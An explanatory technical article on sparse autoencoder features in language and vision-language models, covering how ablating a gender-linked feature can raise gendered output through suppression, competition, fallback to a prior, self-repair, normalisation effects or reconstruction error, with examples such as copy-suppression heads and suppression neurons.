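# Suppressor and generator features in sparse autoencoders: can removing a gender feature release gendered output?

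## What generator and suppressor features are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger model as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Many features are active on a recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Hebrew script. Some are active mainly on gendered material, such as pronouns, words for women or photographs of men. Researchers test what such a feature does by removing it while the larger model runs and comparing the output with and without it.

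Suppose that removing a gender-linked feature makes a model's text more gendered, the opposite of what most people would expect. The model used to write "the nurse finished their shift" and now writes "the nurse finished her shift". One possible explanation, called the suppressor hypothesis, is that the feature had been holding "her" back. But removing a feature can raise an output in several other ways, and telling them apart requires an exact account of what "holding back" means inside a model.

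### From internal state to next word

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

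After the last layer the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Candidate $t$ has its own output vector $u_t$, and its score, the logit $z_t$, is the dot product of $u_t$ with the final state (after a rescaling step). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Anything that adds to the final state a vector pointing away from $u_{\text{she}}$ therefore lowers the logit of "she".

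Work on SAEs also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network's state at a given middle layer is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder. The weights can be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) note in *AbsTopK* that the sign of a single weight can decide between "king" and "queen" when the context involves a monarch.

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images as well as text. Some write text about an image, which they process as extra tokens that go through the same layers as the words. Others, such as CLIP, only place images and texts in a shared space and compare them. CLIP has no next-word logits, so the "output" that a feature raises or lowers is a similarity score or the ranking of images that a search returns.

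### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, they are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's state at one token, $f(x)$ is the list of feature activations, one number per feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$ from those activations. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so a feature with activation $f_i$ contributes $f_i d_i$ to $\hat{x}$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most activations at zero. The reconstruction is never exact, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the SAE error as the difference, $x - \hat{x}$.

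*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and a million features, with a training target of 10 to 150 active on a typical token. Every layer has SAEs on the output of the attention heads, on the output of the layer's other main block (the MLP), and on the residual stream after both.

The function $\sigma$ determines which activations survive. Three versions are common:

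- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.
- JumpReLU sets everything below a positive threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves larger values as they are. Each feature learns its own threshold.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest.

Activations cannot fall below zero with the first two. TopK alone could keep a negative number if fewer than $k$ values were positive. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) add a ReLU in their code to rule this out, and report that it makes no visible difference to training because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) also applies ReLU before TopK, in SAEs for images. The reason for wanting non-negative activations is partly conceptual. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find differences between language models, requires them because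 features should be additive, meaning that a feature is either absent or present to some degree.

A standard feature is either off or adds a positive multiple of $d_i$, so it cannot lower "she" by going negative. It can lower "she" in two other ways. Its decoder direction can point away from $u_{\text{she}}$, which makes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot u_{\text{she}})$ negative (individual entries of $d_i$ can have either sign). Its contribution can also change what later layers compute, so that those layers lower "she". A feature that acts only through later layers can have a decoder direction that appears unrelated to pronouns.

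Because feature activations cannot be negative, a standard SAE cannot cover both ends of an axis with one feature. Zhu and colleagues show that it needs two, with decoder directions pointing opposite ways. If a model represents male and female as two ends of one axis, a "male" feature that raises "he" would therefore tend to lower "she" as well. Trained SAEs may not match this idealised case, so whether a particular male feature does this has to be tested.

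AbsTopK, the design that Zhu and colleagues propose in the same paper, is the exception to the rule. It keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. In pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, one of its features was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". Removing a feature like that takes away a push toward male words in one sentence and toward female words in the other, so the effect on "she" depends on the input.

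### Ablation, steering and the sign of an effect

A differential feature is one whose activation differs between two sets of inputs, such as photographs of men and photographs of women. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) look for such features in an SAE trained on CLIP's image representations. A difference in activation doesn't show how a feature affects the output, or whether it affects it at all.

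To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its activation to zero during a run and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If the researcher keeps the SAE error, this replaces $x$ with $x - f_i d_i$, which changes nothing where the feature was already off. If the run instead continues from the reconstruction alone, the error is removed too, so the ablated run should be compared with a run on the full reconstruction.

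Steering is a more forceful intervention than ablation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues steer a VLM that writes text by setting one feature to a chosen value at every image token and leaving the other features unchanged. Other researchers add a positive or negative multiple of a direction. The encoder of a standard SAE never produces negative feature values, and steering with them can damage the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a steering coefficient of −500 on one feature of a small Qwen model left the variety of words at 0.94 of its normal level, and −1000 reduced it to 0.58. A change in pronouns at −1000 would therefore be hard to interpret. Ablation and negative steering are different experiments, though papers often use one word for both.

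Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, a study of demographic bias in Google's Gemma 2 models, give a formula for the effect of a feature $f$ on an output $y$:

$$\text{IE} = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid \text{do}(f = 0))$$

The first term is the log-probability of $y$ in the normal run, and the second is the log-probability after ablation. The difference is positive if the feature was making $y$ more likely and negative if removing the feature makes $y$ more likely. Computing this exactly takes a new run for every feature, so they estimate it from gradients. This estimate is known as an attribution score. They rank features by the absolute value of the score, so features that raise the probability of an output and features that lower it appear in the same list.

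A generator feature for an output makes that output more likely when the feature is active. A suppressor feature for an output makes it less likely by acting against that output, not merely by favouring a rival. A release is a rise in an output after ablation, whatever the cause.

The condition about rivals is needed because probabilities must add up to one, so a feature can make "she" less likely just by making another word more likely. Suppose the logits for the next word are 2 for "she", 2 for "he" and 1 for "they", with no other candidates. The probability of "she" is then 42%. A feature that only adds 1 to the logit for "they" lowers the probability of "she" to 33%, and ablating the feature brings it back to 42%. That is a release, and the formula above gives a negative effect on "she", but the feature is only a generator for "they" because it leaves the logit for "she" unchanged.

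If the feature in the example adds 1 to the logit for "they" and also subtracts 1 from the logit for "she", the probability of "she" is about 16% with the feature on and returns to 42% when the feature is ablated. This feature is both a generator for "they" and a suppressor for "she". It can be both because each term describes a feature's relation to a particular output, so calling something "a suppressor feature" is not very informative without naming the output. Ablating one feature can shift many logits at once, and Gao and colleagues treat shifts confined to a few logits as a sign of a good SAE.

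Logits distinguish the two made-up cases, but a logit has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. "Lowers the logit of 'she'" therefore has to mean lowers it relative to some reference, such as the average over the vocabulary or a set of unrelated words. The effect also depends on context because later layers are not linear. A feature may lower the logit of "she" after "the nurse said that" and have no effect on it after "my sister said that".

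### Three uses of "suppress"

The literature uses "suppress" for at least three things, and a reader who searches it for suppressor features will mostly find the other two.

In this article, "suppress" describes what a feature does to an output, but the word far more often describes what an experimenter does to a feature. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports results for "targeted feature suppression", meaning ablation by the researcher. Pach and colleagues likewise write of steering a model to "insert or suppress" a concept. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* uses the word both ways in a single sentence when it says that suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppresses the model's production of French. As defined above, that feature is a generator for French, so ablating it reduces French output, as expected, whereas ablating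 a suppressor increases the output it suppresses.

The remaining use concerns a trained model that carries some information in its middle layers but does not express it. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed VLMs pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. They found that female associations peaked partway through the network and faded before the output, while male associations kept growing. A suppressor feature could produce this pattern, but so could layers that amplify the male signal and not the female one. Measuring each layer shows where a signal fades, but finding out whether any particular feature pushes it down requires intervening on features.

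### Four measures of gendered output

"More gendered" is also ambiguous. It can refer to any of at least four quantities that studies measure, and an ablation can raise one while another stays the same or falls.

The simplest measure is the share of responses that mark a person as male or female. A separate measure is the balance between female and male among those responses. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL, an openly available VLM, pictures of an unidentifiable hairdresser. When they asked what the hairdresser was doing, none of its 60 answers mentioned gender, but when they told it to guess male or female, it chose male for 88% of the same images. For a second model, LLaVA, the question even changed which gender was more common. It called the hairdresser female in 27% of its open descriptions and male in 8%, but chose male 97% of the time when forced to guess.

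An ablation could therefore take a model from 10 female and 10 male captions in a hundred to 30 of each. The total share of gendered captions would triple, but the balance between female and male would stay the same. A forced-choice test could not detect this release because every answer is gendered by design.

Stereotyped association is the link between gender and something that ought to be irrelevant to it, usually an occupation. Shan and Mueller have a model assign "female" or "male" to 41 professions, and measure how far the answers depart from an even split by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

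$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the model's answers and $R$ is the even one. The number has no direction. A shift towards "female" and an equal shift towards "male" score the same, and a model that answered "male" for every job would get the worst possible score without distinguishing nurses from engineers. A rise in KL after ablation is therefore not yet a release of anything in particular; someone has to look at which answer became more common. Shan and Mueller did look in one case outside gender. Ablating the features with the highest attribution scores raised their measure of education bias by 75.5%, and the answers showed why: the model had begun to say "Bachelor's degree" for jobs of every kind.

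The fourth quantity is correct recognition of gender, which researchers usually want to keep. Shan and Mueller test it with names, and the larger of their two Gemma models assigns the expected gender to 87.3% of them. In their experiments, recognition and stereotyping changed separately. Ablating features tied to gendered names cut the profession bias by 6.1% and improved accuracy on names by 0.8%. For race, some ablations left accuracy on names intact but raised the profession bias by more than 95%.

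A gendered word can be recognition or a guess depending on the input, so it helps to separate inputs that show gender clearly from those that don't. *BioPro* (2025), a method for reducing gender bias in image captions, treats these two kinds of images separately. If removing a feature makes a captioning model write "woman" more often, the feature may have been blocking an accurate description in images where gender is clear, while in images where it is unclear, removing the feature has let the model guess.

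## How removing a feature can raise an output

Let $m$ be any of these measures of gendered output, such as the log-probability of "she" after "the nurse said that", or the logit of "she" compared with that of an unrelated word. To a first approximation, the sign of a single dot product determines whether ablating a feature raises or lowers $m$. This approximation sometimes fails, and even an exactly measured release has several possible causes besides a suppressor.

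### The first-order effect

Ablating feature $i$ while keeping the SAE error moves the model's state from $x$ to $x - f_i d_i$. For a small step, a smooth function changes by roughly the dot product of the step with the function's gradient, the vector $\nabla_x m$ that points in the direction in which $m$ rises fastest. So

$$m(x - f_i d_i) - m(x) \;\approx\; -f_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m)$$

The activation $f_i$ is positive wherever the feature is on, so the sign of ablation's effect on $m$ depends only on the dot product of the decoder direction and the gradient, $d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$. Ablation lowers $m$ when this product is positive, as expected for a generator, and raises $m$ when it is negative, as expected for a suppressor. For example, removing a feature with an activation of 4 and a dot product of −0.3 should raise $m$ by about 1.2. When the feature is on at several tokens, the contributions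 add.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores SAE features with this formula, subtracting the normal run from the ablated run, so a release gets a positive score. Shan and Mueller subtract in the other order, which would give the same release a negative score. The order of subtraction is worth checking before comparing results across papers.

Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used a version that takes more computation and averages the gradient over ten points between the normal activation and its replacement.

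Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out the leading error. For a feature ablation it is $\tfrac{1}{2} f_i^2\, d_i^\top H d_i$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. They divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate, which for a feature gives

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{f_i\,|d_i^\top H d_i|}{2\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x m|}$$

The estimate is reliable when the ratio is far below 1, but when the ratio is near 1, the estimate's size or even its sign may be wrong. Other things being equal, the ratio grows with the activation, so the estimate is least reliable for strongly active features, which are the ones researchers tend to pick. The error comes mainly from the layers after the intervention. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and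 the two were almost uncorrelated. Inspecting the feature alone therefore won't reveal the error.

The reliability of attribution scores also differs between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and found a correlation of 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other. An attribution score can suggest that a feature is a suppressor, but confirming the sign of its effect requires actually ablating it.

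### The direct path and the later layers

The final state is the current state plus whatever the later components add to it. If $J_k$ describes how the output of later component $k$ changes when $x$ changes, and $S$ is the scale factor of the final rescaling step, then holding $S$ fixed gives, for the logit of token $t$,

$$d_i \cdot \nabla_x z_t = \frac{1}{S}\Big[\, d_i \cdot u_t \;+\; \sum_k (J_k d_i) \cdot u_t \Big]$$

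The term $d_i \cdot u_t$ is the direct effect, which goes straight to the logits. The sum is the indirect effect, which passes through later layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the direct effect as the change in the logits when one component is changed and all the others are held at their normal values. An ordinary ablation lets everything after the change recompute, so it measures the total effect.

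A feature can directly affect a prediction only if it is active at the token position where the model makes that prediction, because information from any other position has to pass through attention. A feature active on "nurse", several words before the pronoun, therefore has no direct effect on the pronoun. The same holds for features on the image tokens of a captioning model. Comparing $d_i$ with $u_{\text{she}}$ does not require running the model, but it is informative only for features active at the last token before the pronoun.

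A feature's direct and indirect effects on an output can have opposite signs. If a feature lowers "she" by 1 directly and raises it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is −0.1, and a ranking by attribution score will put it near the bottom. *AtP* (2024) traced some false negatives in gradient-based scores to this kind of cancellation, and reduced them by zeroing the gradient at one later layer at a time.

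Negative direct effects are also common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the signed contributions of neurons and attention channels to the predicted token in eighteen models. The contributions against that token came to a median of seven times the net total. Oskin attributes most of this to the model keeping its internal state organised, and does not think it is a rival circuit. If SAE features behave similarly, many of them will slightly lower the score of "she" along with those of thousands of other words, so the comparison with unrelated words matters.

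### Competition between words

Suppose the next word can be "she", "he" or "they", with logits 1, 1 and 2 while some feature is on. The probabilities are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. There are at least three features whose removal would make the text more gendered:

| | she | he | they | Gendered share | Logit of "she" against an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.42 | (baseline) |
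| A: remove a feature that lowered "she" by 2 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.76 | rises by 2 |
| B: remove a feature that raised "they" by 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 | unchanged |
| C: remove a feature that lowered "she" and "he" by 2 each | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 | rises by 2 |

B has a larger release than A, even though B's feature was only a generator for "they". C contains a suppressor, but its probabilities are identical to those in B because lowering one logit by 2 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the other two by 2. The frequencies of "she", "he" and "they" alone therefore can't distinguish B from C, but comparing these pronouns with another word, such as "table", can.

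The choice of reference word matters. The gap between the logits of "she" and "they" widens by 2 in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. The gap between "she" and "he" widens in A but doesn't reveal the suppressor in C. A feature may also affect an unrelated word such as "table", so an average over many unrelated words is a safer reference than a single one.

An attribution score for the log-probability of "she" has the same weakness as the probabilities. For the direct path, and leaving out the scale factor, its gradient is

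$$u_{\text{she}} - \sum_s p(s)\, u_s$$

The dot product of this vector with $d_i$ is the feature's push on "she" minus its average push on all words, weighted by their current probabilities. The formula predicts that ablation will raise the log-probability of "she" by 1.58 in A and 1.15 in B, while the exact increases are 1.14 and 0.69. Both features have the sign expected of a suppressor, though only one of them acts on "she".

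Researchers who patch activations (overwrite part of a model's state with values from another run) have also met this problem. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities, partly because logits can show that a component demotes an answer. After softmax, the component may seem to have no effect, because a low probability and a slightly lower one are both close to zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also argues that probability can miss components with negative effects. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the logit of the correct option against the average over all four options, to catch components that help an answer by lowering its rivals. That suits the paper's purpose, but in the example above such a measure would rise in both A and B, because "they" is part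 of the average.

### Falling back on a prior

Removing a feature that carries evidence about the input moves a model's output towards its prior, the output it would give with information about the task but not about the individual sentence. This prior can be more gendered than the answer based on evidence. Marks and colleagues measure the model's "prior" performance by setting every component to its average over the task's inputs.

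A captioning model might have a feature that is active when a person's face is hidden. With the feature on, the model writes "a person in a hard hat". Without it, the model processes the picture like any other and writes "a man in a hard hat", because most captions in its training data mention gender. The feature indicated that gender was unclear, and the word "man" came from the model's default behavior. Removing a female feature can have a similar effect. The VLMs that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested mostly answered "male" when they could not determine gender, so removing the evidence for "female" from such a model should produce more male answers even if nothing had been suppressing "male".

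The line between suppressing an output and removing evidence against a default is not sharp. If later layers add "man" by default but hold it back when they receive evidence of a hidden face, then a feature that carries this evidence lowers "man" indirectly. But the effect isn't specific to that feature, since removing the evidence in any other way should raise "man" just as much.

Suppose the model writes "he" for 10% of women with the feature on, and for 70% of people photographed from behind. Fallback could explain a rise from 10% to 70% after ablation, but not the last 15 points of a rise to 85%, because those exceed the rate when the picture itself lacks the evidence. Fallback also makes the answers to different inputs more alike, whereas removing a suppressor can leave them as different as before. A blank image would be a poor stand-in for missing evidence, because the blankness itself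 may affect the output.

### Self-repair

When a component goes missing, later components often restore part of what it contributed. Researchers call this self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta \text{DE}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in the logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If an attention head was adding 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. To turn the removal of this generator into a release, they would have to restore more than 0.5.

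In earlier experiments, later parts of the network usually restored less than the intervention removed. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit and now lowered it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where two attention heads that normally lower logits accounted for 39% of the recovery on one task by lowering them less.

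Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. The average repair was again incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Self-repair is therefore a plausible reason why removing a feature occasionally raises gendered output on a single prompt, but it is a weaker explanation for a rise that persists in the average over many prompts. More often, self-repair makes both suppressor and generator features appear less important than they are.

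Two studies from 2026 describe the mechanism differently. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. Removing all three lowered the margin of the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. Gong and colleagues also removed the three main heads while freezing the backups they had identified at their normal outputs. The margin then fell sharply, which confirms that those backups had been compensating.

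Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the signal in those neurons by degrees, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to the value it has for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

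$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of those 68. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights because they oppose the signal in proportion to its strength, whether or not anything is ablated. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted results at doses left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The large share of counterweights may not be typical, because the study chose directions tied to words about truth and falsity and covered only one task.

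The two accounts are partly compatible. At the normal dose, a direction contributes $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$. If these terms cancel, the direction contributes nothing in the intact model and looks like a dormant backup, even though its slope is fixed.

Ablation alone can't always show whether a gender feature is a suppressor or a generator. Suppose a feature adds 1 to "she" directly, but removing it raises "she" by 0.3. This could happen if a counterweight in later layers subtracts 1.3 in proportion to the feature. Doubling the feature should then lower "she" by a further 0.3, which makes the feature a suppressor that acts through those layers. The same ablation result could also come from a backup that adds 1.3 only when the feature is missing. In that case, doubling the feature should raise "she" by 1, and the feature is a generator that the backup more than replaces.

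### Activations outside the normal range

Models have no training in what to do with a state that no input would produce, and one way this can raise an output involves no later attention head or MLP at all. Before computing logits, a transformer divides its final state by a number proportional to the state's length. Ablation often shortens the state, so the division shrinks it less and the remaining logits grow. Rushing and Nanda derive

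$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big) z + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta \text{DE}$$

with $S$ and $S'$ the scale factors before and after ablation, and logits measured from their average over the vocabulary. Take a word with logit 10 and a component that adds 0.1 to it. If removing the component changes the scale by 2%, the logit rises by 0.2 and falls by about 0.1, so the removal of a small generator looks like a release. The unrelated-word comparison doesn't help here, because a word with a logit near zero hardly moves. Freezing the scale factor at its normal value does.

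When Rushing and Nanda replaced one attention head's output with zeros, the state vector became shorter on every token they tested. Replacing it with the head's output on other text shortened the vector on 91% of tokens. Zeroing another head, in the model's last layer, sometimes raised the right word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word. Across models, rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues put rescaling's share at no more than 4.5% in their experiment, which used values from a matched statement instead of zeros.

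Setting a feature to zero is more unnatural for some features than for others. On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, zeroing an activation is a dose of $\lambda = 2m/\Delta$, where $m$ is now the midpoint between the activation's values on two matched inputs and $\Delta$ is the value on the other input minus the value on this one. A gender feature with activation 5 on a sentence about a woman and 0 on the matching sentence about a man has a midpoint of 2.5 and a difference of −5. Zeroing it gives $\lambda = -1$, because zero is its normal value on the other sentence. A feature with activations of 5 and 3 on those sentences has a midpoint of 4 and a difference of −2, so zeroing it gives $\lambda = -4$, far beyond the −1 that a change of gender would produce. Differential features, which are on for both groups but stronger for one, are therefore easy to over-ablate. Setting this second feature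 to 3 would better test the effect of its gender difference.

To test whether an effect comes from disturbance in general, one can remove something else of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in a vision model, using substitutes that match the real ablation in size and position but are unrelated to what the removed block computed. It found that compensation by other blocks depended on the removed block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues ran a similar check with 16 wrong sets of heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because removing them did comparable damage. Removing these sets did not identify the backup heads. A random SAE feature is usually off, so removing it changes nothing. The control feature should therefore be active on the same input, with a similar $f_i$.

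### Reconstruction error and split concepts

If a run continues from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and not from $x$, the measured change has two parts:

$$m(\hat{x} - f_i d_i) - m(x) = \big[m(\hat{x} - f_i d_i) - m(\hat{x})\big] + \big[m(\hat{x}) - m(x)\big]$$

Only the part in the left-hand brackets is the effect of removing the feature. The other part is the effect of discarding the SAE error, which would be the same whichever feature the researcher chose. This second effect can be large. Marks and colleagues report that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupts the model. If the error held information that kept a caption neutral, discarding it would raise gendered output even without removing the feature.

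*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) removed eight features, one at a time, from a network that recognises aircraft. It compared each ablation with a run on the full reconstruction, so that reconstruction error would not be counted as an effect of the ablation. Removing a feature across the whole image lowered the logit of the correct aircraft by 0.098 on average and changed none of the predictions, while removing random features had no measurable effect. Blurring the part of the image where the feature was strongest, along with its surroundings, lowered the logit by 4.503 and changed 22% of the predictions. Sharma attributes the gap to evidence being spread over several features and places, which means that zeroing one feature understates the role of the concept. Blurring also destroys more than the concept, so some of the gap may not be due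 to this spread.

Ablating a feature can also release gendered output when an SAE has split one concept between features. Suppose it has divided "woman in the picture" into one feature that raises the probability of "nurse" and another that raises the probability of "woman". Ablating the first makes "nurse" less likely and leaves more probability for "woman". Gendered nouns then increase, even though the researcher has removed part of the model's representation of gender. Ablating both features should reverse the increase.

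Splitting can also hide a suppressor. If two features each suppress "she" and either is enough alone, removing both is necessary to release it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such arrangements to an OR gate, a circuit that is on when at least one of its inputs is on. They note that adding a component to a run that lacks it can reveal an effect that removing it from a normal run misses.

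### Telling the causes apart

If an ablation kept the SAE error, adding $f_i d_i$ back at the same place only recreates the original run. If the ablation was run on the reconstruction without the SAE error, any release that remains after the feature is restored must come from the missing error. To learn more about the feature, a researcher can add it to a similar input where it is normally off and check whether "she" becomes less likely.

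If freezing a later component removes the release, that component carried the effect, but the result doesn't distinguish self-repair from an indirect suppressor. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which the changed value reaches only one later component at a time. Blocking a path through attention requires freezing the heads' outputs, because freezing only the attention weights fixes which earlier tokens a head reads from and still lets it pass on altered content from those tokens. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), 0.90 of the effect of swapping a whole state survived when the attention weights stayed at their normal values.

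The table shows the results expected from each possible cause when ablating a feature makes "she" more likely. "Logit" means the logit of "she" relative to those of unrelated words, with the final scale factor frozen.

| Cause of the release | Direct effect of the feature on "she" | Amplifying the feature | Removing it by degrees | Removing random active features of equal size | Freezing later components | Restoring or inserting the feature |
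|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor, direct | Negative | Logit falls | Logit rises steadily | No similar rise | Rise remains | Logit falls |
| Suppressor, through later layers | Zero, or outweighed by the indirect effect | Logit falls | Logit rises, usually steadily | No similar rise | Rise disappears | Logit falls |
| Competition | About zero; positive on a rival word | Probability falls, logit unchanged | Probability rises, logit unchanged | No similar rise | Rise remains if the feature raised the rival directly | Probability falls, logit unchanged |
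| Fallback to a prior | Often none | Output moves further from the default | Rise levels off at the no-evidence answer | Similar only if they carry the same evidence | Rise mostly disappears | Output moves away from the default |
| Self-repair by a backup | Positive | Logit rises | May dip before it rises | No similar rise | Rise turns into a fall | Logit rises where no backup is active |
| Activations outside the normal range | No fixed sign | No consistent opposite effect | Little change until the dose is large | Similar rise | Freezing the scale factor may be enough | No consistent effect |
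| SAE reconstruction error | Unrelated to the rise | Does not cancel the rise | Rise is there before any removal | Same rise | Depends on what the error contained | Rise remains after restoring |
| Split concept | About zero; positive on a related gendered word | Related word gains, "she" loses | Probability rises, logit unchanged | No similar rise | Rise remains if the parts act directly | Related word returns |

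## Known suppressors and generators outside gender

The clearest suppressors researchers have found in language models are attention heads and neurons, which are parts of the model itself, not of an SAE. Changing SAE features has also released outputs in experiments on unfamiliar names and on claims of consciousness, but those results could more easily have other causes. Features that control the output language of a multilingual model are a good example of generator features.

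### An attention head that prevents repetition

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Copy Suppression* examines one head, L10H7, in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

One set of the head's weights determines which tokens it reads from, and another determines what it writes. The researchers tested the writing weights by giving the head one token at a time. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They tested the reading weights by pairing each token the model might be about to predict with every token the head might read. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token matched most strongly with itself.

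These tests show what the head can do, but not how much of its effect on ordinary text comes from doing it. The researchers therefore designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression, and calculated

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

Each $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after an ablation, over a large sample of web text. MA (mean ablation) replaces the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average, and CSPA is the ablation that preserves copy suppression. The result was 76.9%, where 100% would mean copy suppression is all the head does.

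Most of L10H7's effect on the model's accuracy in predicting text comes from its direct effect on the logits. The head is therefore a direct suppressor of the repeated word. An ordinary ablation understates its strength because another head, L11H10, also suppresses repeated words and often compensates when L10H7 is missing. This compensation is a form of the self-repair described earlier.

L10H7 makes the model less likely to output whichever word it is about to repeat. In a text that has already used "she", removing such a head could make "she" more likely for reasons unrelated to gender. Comparing "she" with a word that does not occur in the text would not reveal this, because the head would not affect that word. At least some comparison words in a gender experiment should therefore be words that the text has already used and the model is likely to repeat.

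The researchers used the same weight test to identify two heads in GPT-2 Medium, and they found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, another family of open models. It is unclear why such heads form. Removing the direct effect of L10H7 changed GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident overall, so the head may exist to moderate the model's confidence, but the researchers note that its influence on confidence could be a side effect.

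### Suppression neurons

Like an SAE feature, an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The dot product of $w_{\text{out}}$ with each token's output vector gives the neuron's direct effect on that token without running the model.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used this calculation to find suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a group of related tokens and leave most others almost unchanged. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another lowers the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Two statistics identify such neurons automatically. High kurtosis means a few tokens receive effects far larger than the rest, and negative skew means those large effects are mostly reductions.

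Gurnee and colleagues applied the test to five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from different random starting weights. In all five, neurons that raise a group of tokens became more common after the middle of the network, and the number of suppression neurons increased sharply in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result. Some late neurons raise or lower second-person pronouns as a group.

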